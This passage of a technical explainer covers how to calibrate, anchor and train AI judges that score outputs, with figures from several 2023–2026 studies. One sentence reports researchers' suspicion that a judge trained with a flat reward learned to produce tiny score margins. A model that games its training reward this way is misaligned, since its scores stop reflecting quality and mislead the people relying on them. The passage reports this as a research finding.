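Schmidt and colleagues also turn each calibrated score into a number between 0 and 1 by averaging the five pass chances, weighted by discrimination. The document at 1.5 in the example gets 0.78 when $\alpha$ is 0 and 0.38 when $\alpha$ is −3. They then tested whether this number matches the probability that an annotator finds the document useful. If it does, about 30% of the grades for documents near 0.3 should be "useful" or better. The average error was 0.054, even though the fit used no human grades. The error was much larger when the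 number was read as the probability of a lower grade, "on topic" (0.167), or a higher one, "answers the question" (0.187). A team that wants to read the number as a probability therefore needs some human grades to find out which grade it corresponds to.

The annotators answered four questions that Schmidt and colleagues had modelled on the criteria, and this probably raised the agreement. A more independent check used grades that assessors at the US standards institute NIST had given years earlier, under their own guidelines. Calibration raised the correlation with these grades by only 0.031 for the 2019 queries, which could be chance, and by 0.054 for the 2020 queries. So the evidence that calibration helps is good, but how much it helps may depend on how closely the criteria match what the graders care about. The researchers work for Cohere, which sells two of the 14 search models they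 compared using the method.

With a smaller judge, the method cost $3.72 per query on the NIST data, or about 1.3 cents per document. Using half the judgements cut the cost per query to $1.87 and changed the average score of any search system by at most 0.009.

Scores are comparable only within one fit. Adding a document requires new judgements and a refit, which can change the older scores, so the method suits a fixed collection better than a stream of new outputs. The criteria seem to carry over to new datasets fairly well. When Schmidt and colleagues kept the difficulties and discriminations from other datasets and fitted only $\tau$ and $\alpha$ to a new one, the model predicted the judge's answers far better than the average pass rates did.

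### Using shared criteria for essays and advice

Relevance suits this method because its criteria can be ordered from easy to hard. A document that answers the question directly is nearly always on topic, so one number can show how far along that order it gets. The criteria for many kinds of writing can't be ordered this way. Of the two lease summaries from the start, one is accurate but thin, and the other is thorough but gives the wrong year. Each passes a criterion that the other fails, so neither ranks clearly above the other.

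The criteria also have to be equally demanding for every prompt. "Answers the question directly" is a fair test of a reply about train times, but good advice on whether to leave a job may set out the considerations without recommending a choice. If all the replies to the job prompt fail this criterion, the fit lowers $\alpha$, and good advice gets low scores.

Finally, the tournament judges have to reward the same quality that the criteria measure. If judges choose essays for their style while the criteria concern argument, a higher tournament score won't correspond to a higher pass rate. The formula can't represent this mismatch, since $\tau$ can only stretch the tournament scores or squeeze them towards a single value.

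A team that wants to try the method on advice could start with a ladder such as this:

1. The reply addresses the person's actual situation.
2. It suggests at least one step that the person could take.
3. It explains the main risk of that step.
4. It covers what to do if the step fails.

Before trusting any scores, the team should check that fewer replies pass each higher rung, that replies which pass a high rung usually pass the lower ones, and that pass rates rise with the tournament score within each prompt. Essential requirements, such as a safe dose, should be separate conditions for passing rather than rungs on the ladder. If one ladder can't cover all the prompts, the team can use one for each type of task, but then scores are comparable only within a type. Schmidt and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a version with separate scores for qualities such as correctness and safety,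 each with its own criteria.

### Showing the judge a reference answer

An anchor that takes less work is a reference answer, an answer of known quality that the judge reads alongside the output it is scoring. The evaluator writes or selects one good answer per prompt, then tells the judge what grade it deserves and how to use it.

The explanation seems to matter as much as the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 model judges on five datasets with human preferences. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. The judges agreed with people this often:

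| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Reference that the judge wrote itself | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, little guidance | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference, detailed guidance | 79.1% |

The detailed guidance told the judge to check facts against the reference and to consider how closely each output matched the reference's quality. References also raised agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, as one would expect if the reference gives them a common standard.

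All these figures are for choosing between two outputs. Shi and colleagues report that references also improve pointwise scoring. They should arguably matter more there, since a judge with one output has nothing else to compare it with. But higher accuracy doesn't prove that the reference fixed the scale. Some of the gain probably came from facts in GPT-4o's answer that the judge otherwise lacked.

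One reference also marks only one level, so a judge shown an example of a 5 can still be too harsh or too lenient about everything below it. Adding a second reference that deserves a 2 would help, and with references at several levels the method becomes much like the teachers' anchor stories.

The main assumption is that good answers resemble the reference. Shi and colleagues' prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference, so a lease summary that correctly mentions the deposit could lose marks if the reference left it out. For tasks with many good answers, the team should either tell the judge to use the reference as a guide to the expected quality rather than the content, or supply two good references that differ.

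### Calibrating a cheap judge on human grades

A team can also leave the judge alone and correct its scores afterwards. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, describes the usual approach, in which a cheap judge scores everything and a trusted source labels a small sample. With people as the trusted source, the steps are:

1. Have the cheap judge score every output.
2. Draw a random sample and have people grade it without seeing the judge's scores.
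3. Split the graded outputs into two parts. On the first, fit a curve that gives the average human grade for each judge score. A common choice is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls.
4. Check the curve on the second part.
5. Apply it to all the outputs that nobody graded.

The judge's scores can be badly off before this correction. In public data that Sood reanalysed, the small model GPT-4.1-nano had scored 480 responses from 0 to 1, and the much stronger GPT-5 stood in for the trusted grader. The small model scored 86.3% of the responses at 0.85 or higher, while GPT-5 scored only 47.9% that high. A team relying on the small model with a pass mark of 0.85 would have accepted nearly twice as many responses as it meant to.

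Calibration can correct the level of these scores but can't separate responses that received the same score. The small model gave exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of the responses. If those responses had an average trusted grade of 0.78, the curve would change all their scores to 0.78, including those of the best and the worst. The calibrated scores would be useful for estimating how good a system is on average, but of little use for deciding which of its outputs to send.

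This method requires people to grade a sample of outputs, and the curve's accuracy depends on that sample. The sample has to cover the range of scores that matters, so a team that sets a pass mark near the top needs plenty of graded outputs there. The method also assumes that a judge score will keep the same meaning for new outputs. Sood warns that a single curve can fail if the relationship between judge scores and human grades varies with the type of task or the length of the response, even when the curve looks accurate on average.

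Some evidence suggests that it does vary. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), a study of AI scores for research papers, found that differences between fields remained after an overall calibration. It also found that changing the prompt could bring the scores closer to the human level while leaving their ranking no closer to the human ranking, or even further from it. A team should therefore check level and ranking separately.

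The search experiment shows how an average can hide the problem. On one collection, a single curve for all queries predicted the judge's answers to the five criteria with an average calibration error of 0.007, compared with 0.017 for the method that fits $\tau$ and $\alpha$ to each query. Yet the single curve was less accurate for 97.8% of individual queries. Its predictions were too high for some queries and too low for others, so the errors cancelled in the average.

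### How a bad anchor shows

With three or more anchor outputs, an unreliable anchor tends to sit away from the line that relates scores to grades. In the lease example, an anchor that lawyers graded 3 should score 0. If it scores 0.8, the lawyers may have misgraded it, or the judges may be rewarding something that the lawyers ignored. The team can leave out each anchor in turn and recalculate the grades. If leaving one out changes which outputs pass, that anchor should be rechecked.

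A reference answer can fail without any such sign, because there is only one. A simple test is to replace it with a different answer of the same quality. If the scores change much, the judge is probably matching content instead of applying a standard.

After fitting, an unexpected order of difficulty can signal a problem with the shared criteria. On the NIST data, Entity/Detail Match was easier to pass than Information Utility, and the difficulty of Thorough Treatment rose to 7.27, which means that few documents could pass it. Two criteria that remain correlated after the fit accounts for each document's score may be measuring the same thing. Schmidt and colleagues treat a remaining correlation above 0.2 as a warning, and 3 of the 10 pairs of criteria exceeded that threshold on their main collection.

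They also tried 16 versions of the rubric to see what would undermine the results. Rewording the criteria, reordering them or changing their number never reversed a clear difference between two search systems. All 20 reversals came from rubrics designed to fail: 17 from one with only easy criteria, 2 from one with only hard criteria, and 1 from one that ignored the query. When all the criteria are easy, the better documents score at or near the maximum, so their scores can't show how far apart they are.

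An error that all the anchors share is the hardest to find. If one lenient lawyer graded every anchor a point too high, the anchors would still fall on a perfect line, and every new summary would also score a point too high. Criteria can also share a blind spot. One of the search collections has questions that need two facts from two documents, but the criteria assess each document alone, so another document about the first fact can outrank the only document that contains the second fact. Three model judges compared the documents that the method ranked highest with those that the benchmark's own labels marked as relevant. The judges reached a verdict on 8 of these questions and preferred the benchmark's documents every time.

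## Training a single-output scorer on preference pairs

Many teams want their own scorer because they have too many outputs for people or a large commercial model to judge. Often their only labels are pairwise preferences.

The standard reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, can learn from pairwise preference labels using the Bradley–Terry loss. But the number comes without an explanation, so a low score doesn't show which criterion the output failed.

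A generative judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, so it can work through a rubric. Teams usually train such judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each evaluation. Choosing that reward is difficult when nobody has graded the outputs.

### Rewarding the right order

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the judge for putting the two outputs in the right order. The judge reads the prompt and one output, describes what an ideal answer would look like, and scores the output from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. It scores the other output separately. If the preferred output gets the higher score, the judge gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. There are no labels for what either score should be.

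The 22,000 training pairs involved no human preferences. For 17,000 prompts from chatbot users, the worse output was a model's answer to a distorted version of the prompt. For the other 5,000 prompts, which were mathematics problems, the worse output was a solution with the wrong final answer.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pairwise judges on the same pairs. They compared the two kinds on a benchmark of outputs with checkable answers, using models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

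| Model size | Pairwise judge, one order | Pairwise judge, right in both orders | Single-output judge | Single-output judge, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 59.2% | 39.1% | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| 70 billion | 72.9% | 61.2% | 65.0% | 13.7% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the single-output judge does better than a pairwise judge that has to be right in both orders. But that test requires two correct verdicts from the pairwise judge, so random guessing would pass only 25% of the time, compared with about 50% for a single-output judge that gave random scores. It seems fairer to use the pairwise judge's accuracy in one order and give the single-output judge half a point for each tie. That raises the single-output figures to 58.5% and 71.9%, almost level with the pairwise judge.

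Averaging several scores per output helps substantially, probably because it breaks ties. Averaging 32 scores, the larger single-output judge reached 74.8%, compared with 73.7% for the pairwise judge with 32 votes. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, averaging raised the single-output judge's accuracy from 50.6% to 65.1%, slightly below the pairwise judge's 67.0%.

### Scoring each output several times

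Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, use repeated scores during training as well. Their judge starts with fixed criteria for the type of task, such as usefulness for chat, and adds one to three criteria of its own. It marks the output on each criterion and then gives an overall score. Training on a pair works like this:

1. The judge scores each output several times, always without seeing the other one.
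2. The program averages the scores for each output.
3. A score for the preferred output earns a reward if it is above the rejected output's average.
4. A score for the rejected output earns a reward if it is below the preferred output's average.

In symbols, a score $s^+$ for the preferred output earns

$$R(s^+) = \begin{cases} f(s^+ - \bar{s}^-) & \text{if } s^+ > \bar{s}^- \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

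where $\bar{s}^-$ is the rejected output's average. The function $f$ gives 1.2 for a margin of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. The rule for the rejected output is the mirror image. Here is an example with four scores each:

| Output | Scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8, 7, 7, 4 | 6.5 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.2, 0 |
| Rejected | 5, 6, 7, 4 | 5.5 | 1.2, 1.2, 0, 1.4 |

When the scorer gives the preferred output a 4 and the rejected output a 7, neither evaluation gets a reward, and training makes both less likely.

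When Jian and colleagues used a flat reward of 1.3 for any positive margin, the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They think the judge had learned to produce tiny margins. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained with a flat reward but report no such collapse, so a graded reward may not always be necessary.

Jian and colleagues compared their method with a standard reward model they trained on the same pairs. Both started from the open model Qwen3-8B. RewardBench and RM-Bench are collections of output pairs in which one output is known to be better. RM-Bench also varies their style to test whether style distracts the judge.

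| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 78.1% | 71.0% |
| Standard reward model | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| *PaTaRM*, one output at a time | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| *PaTaRM*, shown both outputs | 87.0% | 81.9% |

The standard reward model did better on RewardBench, and *PaTaRM* did better on RM-Bench. The pattern was the same for a 14-billion-parameter model. In the last row, the same trained judge was about three points more accurate when given both outputs, even though it was trained only on single outputs.

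The practical benefit also varies with the model that writes the answers. Jian and colleagues had each scorer pick the best of eight answers and measured how often the chosen answer beat one from a fixed rival model. When a small model wrote the answers, *PaTaRM*'s choices won 20.0% of the time and the standard reward model's won 14.7%. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both won 59.9%.

One weakness is that the judge can score two outputs to the same prompt on different criteria. In an example about cleaning a showerhead, it scored the preferred answer on usefulness, simplicity and safety. It also scored the rejected answer on comprehensiveness, giving it 4 out of 10. The rejected answer would have lost anyway, but an extra criterion could decide a closer case.

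### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

In *Rubric-Arrow*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing the rubric from the prompt alone, so the same criteria apply to both outputs. They train one model to write rubrics and another to judge whether an output meets each criterion. Hard rules have a weight of 3 and general principles a weight of 1.

Yes-or-no marks produce many ties, so Jiang and colleagues use the judge's confidence instead. Each criterion contributes the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", so a "true" at 95% counts as 0.90 and one at 60% counts as 0.20.

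Using probabilities instead of plain marks worked well on one benchmark but hardly helped on another. On 488 pairs from InfoBench, plain marks ordered 312 correctly and tied on 140. Tossing a coin for each tie would have raised the total to about 382, while the probabilities ordered 408 correctly. On 444 pairs from IFBench, the probabilities ordered 315 correctly, compared with about 312 for plain marks with coin tosses for ties. The probabilities broke more than half of the ties correctly, but they also reversed some verdicts that had been right.

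Using confidence also changes what a score means. A contribution of 0.20 may mean that the output is borderline, or only that the judge is unsure.

Training alternates between the two models for three rounds:

- **Training the judge.** The rubric writer stays fixed. The judge scores each output several times, and each score earns 1 if it falls on the correct side of the other output's average. This is *PaTaRM*'s rule with a flat reward.
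- **Training the rubric writer.** The judge stays fixed. The writer drafts several rubrics for a prompt, and each earns 1 if the judge then scores the preferred output higher, or −1 if not. When the successful rubrics have five or more criteria on average, the shortest of them earns 1.1.

The bonus for short rubrics raised average accuracy across ten benchmarks from 72.3% to 73.1%.

Jiang and colleagues also show why it helps to compare each score with an average. Suppose repeated scores for an output follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the preferred output's mean score is higher by $\Delta$. With $n$ scores per output, the chance that a score earns its reward is

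$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, the chance is 76% with one score per output and 82% with six. A judge that tends to score the preferred output higher is therefore less likely to lose its reward because of one odd score on the other side.

Both projects began with a stage that did not rely on preferences alone. Jiang and colleagues first trained their judge on yes-or-no labels from GPT-5-mini, keeping only pairs in which those labels favoured the preferred output. Average accuracy on the ten benchmarks rose from 57.3% without training to 69.3% after this stage and 73.1% after training on preferences. A majority vote over five runs raised it to 75.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came before preference training, although some of it may be due to the probability scores breaking ties.

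Jian and colleagues first trained their smaller judge on scores from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. That barely changed its accuracy on RewardBench (78.1% to 78.3%) and lowered it on RM-Bench (71.0% to 66.4%). Their judge's improvement came from the preference training.

### What a reward for order can't teach

Like the Bradley–Terry loss, a reward for order depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose that two lease summaries both give the wrong end date, and judges prefer the one that covers more terms. A scorer could give them 9 and 8, or 3 and 2. It earns the same reward either way:

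| Preferred summary | Rejected summary | Flat reward | *PaTaRM*'s graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

With a pass mark of 7, a scorer that gives 9 and 8 would accept both summaries, wrong date included.

A graded reward can encourage larger gaps, but it doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores either, because scores of 9 and 6 earn the same reward as scores of 4 and 1. The larger gaps also don't necessarily reflect larger differences in quality. The designers chose the two-point threshold, and it applies equally to pairs on which people nearly split and pairs on which everyone agreed.

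Jian and colleagues recorded how the level moved while their judge trained. These are its average scores for the same RewardBench outputs:

| | Start of preference training | End |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outputs | 7.77 | 6.66 |
| Rejected outputs | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| Gap | 3.22 | 4.62 |

The paper presents the figures as evidence that the judge did not inflate its scores to widen the gap. But the figures also show that a pass mark chosen before training may be wrong afterwards. With a pass mark of 7, the average preferred output passes at the start of training and fails at the end, although the outputs have not changed.

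The level of the scores still isn't arbitrary, because even before this training the judge roughly associates an 8 with a certain quality. In *J1*, that association comes from the original language model and a prompt with a scale from 0 to 10. *PaTaRM* adds descriptions of each score level, along with the larger model's scores, while *Rubric-Arrow* uses labels from GPT-5-mini. If the scores start out too high, however, rewards for ordering outputs correctly won't fix that.

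An outside label can tie the judge's scores to an absolute scale. For example, a team could have lawyers grade some of the summaries, then reduce the judge's reward according to how far its score is from the lawyer's grade. If a lawyer gave the better summary a 3, the judge's reward would then be higher for scores of 3 and 2 than for scores of 9 and 8.

Another option is to calibrate the scores after training, but a single calibration curve would fail if the judge gave two lease summaries 9 and 8 and two equally good contract summaries 3 and 2. Rewarding the judge for ordering each pair correctly does not prevent this.

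### Combining pairs with absolute labels

Before these methods, *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) trained an open model both to compare two outputs and to score one, using the same 1,000 criteria. The comparison data came from 20,000 prompts, each with five outputs already scored from 1 to 5. Pairing the outputs gave ten comparisons per prompt, and the existing scores determined each winner. GPT-4 then explained how the two outputs in each pair differed.

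The criteria differed slightly between the two formats. For scoring, Kim and colleagues described the quality being judged and each of the five score levels. For comparing, they kept only the description of the quality.

They trained one judge on scores and another on comparisons, then merged them. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{scores}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{comparisons}}$$

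The final models used a variant of this average. The results for the larger one were:

| Training | Correlation with GPT-4's scores | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparisons only | not tested | 75.4% |
| One model trained on both | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two models, then merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training one judge on both formats made its scores worse than training it on scores alone, but merging two judges, each trained on a different format, improved both kinds of judgement. Merging two judges trained on the same format did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the formats. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain why. As with the teachers who scored stories, the correlation doesn't show whether the merged judge was too harsh or too lenient.

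Later work has changed the training method more than the goal. Kim and colleagues trained judges to imitate written feedback, whereas *J1*, *PaTaRM* and *Rubric-Arrow* use reinforcement learning to train judges on their own reasoning. The newer judges also write criteria or a description of an ideal answer for each prompt, so the user doesn't have to supply a rubric.

In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) tested whether training on comparisons helps a scorer that also learns from absolute labels. They used 3,911 essays by English learners, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. The baseline model learned from these scores alone, while the other models learned to rank pairs of essays before learning from the scores.

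There were eight versions of this two-stage method, from three choices with two options each:

- The second stage started from the adjustments learned in the first, or also used a fixed summary of each essay from the ranking model.
- The first stage used about 3,000 or about 6,000 pairs.
- It went through the pairs once or up to ten times.

Hallaç and Oğul split the essays into five folds and held out each in turn for testing. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and large errors count more than small ones.

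| | Grammar | Vocabulary | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute labels only | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| Average of the eight versions | 0.666 | 0.602 | 0.635 |
| Best of the eight versions | 0.682 | 0.620 | 0.650 |

Only 4 of the 24 combinations of version and trait beat the baseline. The best gain for each trait was between 0.002 and 0.006, much less than the variation between folds. For grammar, the baseline's result ranged from 0.656 to 0.709 across folds.

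Hallaç and Oğul also report that the two-stage method won in 11 of 15 cases, one for each combination of trait and fold. But this count uses whichever of the eight versions did best on the test essays in each case. If the eight versions and the baseline were equally good and their errors were independent, the best version would beat the baseline 8 times out of 9, or in about 13 of 15 cases. The versions resemble each other, so the expected number of wins is lower, but 11 wins is still not good evidence that the method helps.

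Hallaç and Oğul derived the pairs from the same scores that the second stage used, so the pairs contained no new information about the essays, and the experiment can't show whether newly collected comparisons would help. In *Prometheus 2* the winners also came from existing scores, but GPT-4's explanations added new information, which may partly explain the better result.

Across 120 runs, accuracy at ranking was almost unrelated to accuracy at scoring, with a correlation of 0.05. Training on the pairs for one pass also tended to work better than training for many. A team that uses a ranking stage should therefore decide when to stop it by testing the final scores.

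### Choosing the labels and the tests

Preference pairs are a sensible choice if the scorer only has to compare outputs for the same prompt, as in picking the best of several answers and in many kinds of reinforcement learning. GRPO, the training algorithm used in *J1*, *PaTaRM* and *Rubric-Arrow*, compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, so adding two points to every score doesn't affect training.

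Jiang and colleagues used their scorer in this way to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average result on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 when a standard reward model supplied the rewards. This is good evidence that the scorer ranks outputs well, but little evidence of whether an output with a given score is fit to send.

A team needs absolute labels if it has a pass mark, compares results across prompts or wants to report how good its outputs are. If it has enough of these labels, it should train the scorer on them directly and add comparisons only if they make its scores on held-out outputs more accurate.

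Learning to judge individual criteria can take little data and compute. Xie and colleagues left a 1.7-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its internal states, using GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels for 1,668 outputs, six labels each. On new prompts, the classifier agreed with 87.5% of GPT-4o's labels, after weighting, while the same model agreed with only 51.8% when it wrote its verdicts as text. GPT-4o's labels may be wrong, so people should check a sample.

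A team with many preference pairs but little money for grading can train a scorer on the pairs, then calibrate and test its scores on a smaller sample of human-graded outputs that covers all the team's prompt types.

Accuracy on pairs can't replace a test of the scores against human grades. Suppose people grade four outputs 8, 6, 4 and 2, and a scorer gives them 9.5, 9, 8.5 and 8. The scorer orders all six pairs correctly, and its scores have a correlation of 1 with the human grades. But its scores are 3.75 points too high on average, and with a pass mark of 7 it accepts all four outputs, while only one passes by the human grades.

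Real judgements can also look more accurate when only the choice between two outputs is checked. In their manual check, Xie and colleagues agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's marks on individual criteria, and with its choice of the better output in 96.0% of 50 pairs. An error on one criterion often doesn't change which output wins.

Benchmarks can hide the problem as well. FollowBench and InfoBench were designed to check whether a single output follows its instructions, but Jiang and colleagues turned both into sets of pairs for their evaluation. A team that wants to test grading should keep the outputs separate and run these checks:

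| Test on held-out outputs | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|
| Average difference from human grades, for each type of prompt | Scores are too high for leases and too low for contracts |
| Share of outputs that pass | The scorer accepts 80% and people accept 50% |
| Pairs in which people failed both outputs | The better output passes anyway |
| Pairs in which people passed both outputs | The worse output fails |
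| The same outputs scored before and after each round of training | Scores move although the outputs haven't changed |

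## Measuring how well the two kinds of judgement agree

To check whether a scorer orders outputs as direct comparisons do, a team needs both kinds of judgement on the same pairs, with all the criteria and weights in place:

1. Choose pairs of outputs to the same prompt that resemble the pairs the team cares about.
2. Have the judge score every output on its own, and note the induced preference in each pair. Equal scores count as a tie.
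3. Have the same judge compare the outputs in each pair on the same criteria, once in each order. Count contradictory answers as ties, but keep them separate from the ties the judge declared.
4. Count how often each induced preference goes with each pairwise verdict.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to see how often each method agrees with itself.

The agreement rate between the two methods is hard to interpret without knowing how often each method agrees with itself when repeated. Suppose a judge has the same preferences under both methods, but each method records them correctly for only 90% of pairs. If the errors are independent and there are no ties, the methods agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Each method would also agree with its own repeat in 82% of pairs, so 82% agreement between the methods wouldn't suggest that they apply different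 standards. If each method agreed with itself in 98% of pairs, the same 82% would suggest different standards.

If different people give the scores and make the comparisons, the baseline should be how well two groups agree when both use the same method, as in the earlier test of a single criterion.

The choice of pairs can also change the measured agreement a lot. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a model judge's scores with reference grades for answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts. When the answers came from similar systems, the scores ordered 67.6% of pairs correctly, excluding ties. Adding answers from a deliberately unhelpful system raised this to 88.2%, though the judge was the same.

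A correlation across all prompts can mislead in a similar way. In the same data, the judge's scores correlated with the reference grades at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Some prompts had low grades for every answer, and the scores reflected that without showing which answer was best.

### Several agreement rates from one table

Suppose a team follows these steps for 100 pairs of lease summaries:

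| Separate scores | Pairwise verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same winner | 50 |
| Different | Opposite winner | 4 |
| Different | Tie | 6 |
| Equal | One summary wins | 30 |
| Equal | Tie | 10 |

Of the 100 pairs, the two methods pick the same winner in 50 and opposite winners in 4. Both call a tie in 10, and only one does in the other 36. If a tie counts as an answer like any other, the methods agree on 50 + 10 = 60 pairs, or 60%. If every pair with a tie is excluded, they agree on 50 of the remaining 54, or 93%. Some researchers give half a point when only one method ties, which makes the agreement (60 + 36/2)/100 = 78%.

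When both methods pick a winner, they pick the same one 93% of the time. But this figure covers only about half of the pairs, and with a sample of 54 its 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 97%. If the team replaced one method with the other, it would record the same result 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 33% agreement with three equally likely answers and 50% with two. It's best to publish the whole table.

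Most of the gap between 60% and 93% comes from the 30 pairs with equal scores but a pairwise winner. The table can't show whether the scale is too coarse to record a difference that the judge can detect, or the summaries are equally good and the winner is arbitrary.

Ties have as large an effect in published results. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a model judge called Gemma compared search results that had different relevance grades. It picked the more relevant one in 50.4% of pairs, the less relevant one in 5.9%, and neither in the rest. Its accuracy was about 50% with ties and 89% without. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on AI systems for emotional support, reports 66–76% agreement between model judges with ties and 82–91% without.

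### Two results from 2023

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's two kinds of judgement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that six models had answered. On the first part, the methods agreed in 70% of 1,138 cases with ties counted, and in 97% of the 662 cases where both picked a winner. These figures imply roughly the following breakdown:

| GPT-4's two judgements | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
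| Same winner | 642 | 56% |
| Both tied | 155 | 14% |
| Only one tied | 321 | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 20 | 2% |

Nearly all of the disagreement involved a tie. The results were similar for questions from Chatbot Arena users, where agreement was 72% with ties included and 95% with them excluded. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had a fairly stable internal rubric.

Many of these pairs were probably easy to judge, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. In a harder test, GPT-3.5 wrote both answers, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped. Such reversals count as ties in the agreement figures, so excluding ties also excluded the comparisons in which GPT-4 contradicted itself.

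Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found much more disagreement. They collected ratings from 1 to 7, and separate choices between pairs with "equal" allowed, for answers by a small model called Alpaca-7B. The ratings and choices disagreed in 59% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Ratings and choices | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
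| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both equal | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner when compared | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but equal when compared | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties explain about three quarters of the disagreement for people and even more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But unlike on MT-Bench, reversals were also common. When both methods picked a winner, they picked the same one in only 66% of cases for people and 62% for the model. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all the answers, so they were closer in quality. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the judge, the two methods still disagreed in 50% of comparisons.

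One group of 13 people gave the ratings and another 13 made the choices, so it's unclear how much of the human disagreement came from the change of method. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one of the two was "equal". Scoring the table above the same way gives 63% for people, so their ratings matched other people's choices about as well as one person's choices did. The comparison is rough because the table combines three people's judgements for each method, which should make both the ratings and the choices more stable.

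Annotators may also rate an answer differently when they see it beside another. In another test, they rated both answers from 1 to 7 while looking at the pair. The preferences implied by these ratings disagreed with those from separate ratings on the same scale in 58% of 500 comparisons. But the test did not repeat the separate ratings, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement.

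Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their judgements and found that they weighed density and accuracy differently when rating answers than when comparing them. It isn't clear which method favours density. According to the abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. But in one of the paper's examples, the people comparing chose an answer for its density and found the other dull, while the people rating marked the same answer down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

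The way people judged answers also affected whether training on choices looked better than training on ratings. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and measured how often the picks beat a fixed rival model's answers. When people compared answers directly, the picks of the model trained on choices won 11.2 percentage points more often than unselected answers did, while those of the model trained on ratings won 5.3 points more often. When people rated answers separately, training on choices no longer looked better, with a gain of 4.3 points compared with 5.0 for training on ratings.

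### Separating outputs with equal scores

Whole-number scores can hide a difference that the judge reliably notices when comparing two outputs. In the 2026 paper *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, one AI model that judged speech gave 84–86% of recordings the same score with and without added silence. But when it compared the two versions, it preferred the one with added silence only about 7% of the time.

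Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tried to reduce such disagreements by changing how the judge produces its score. They count a conflict in any of these cases:

- the scores differ, and the pairwise verdict favours the output with the lower score
- the scores differ, and the pairwise verdict is a tie
- the scores are equal, and the pairwise verdict picks a winner

By this definition, the lease example has 4 + 6 + 30 = 40 conflicts in 100 pairs, although the methods pick opposite winners in only four. On 10,800 pairs, Llama-3.1-70B had a conflict rate of 23.3% when it gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5. The rate fell to 14.9% when Wang, Song and colleagues used a 100-point scale and averaged over the scores the judge might have given. For GPT-4o, it fell from 28.0% to 22.6%.

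The averaging works because a language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one down. Normally, the evaluator keeps only the score that the model writes, which is often the most likely one. The alternative is to multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results:

$$\text{average score} = \sum_s s \times P(s)$$

Here the probabilities of all the allowed scores must add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities to two lease summaries:

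| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Summary B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

Both summaries normally get a 4, but the judge leans towards a 5 for A and a 3 for B, so A has the higher average score. If the judge also prefers A in a direct comparison, the two kinds of judgement no longer conflict.

Either change alone produced most of the improvement for Llama-3.1-70B. Averaging on the five-point scale lowered the conflict rate to 17.1%, and the finer scale lowered it to 17.9%.

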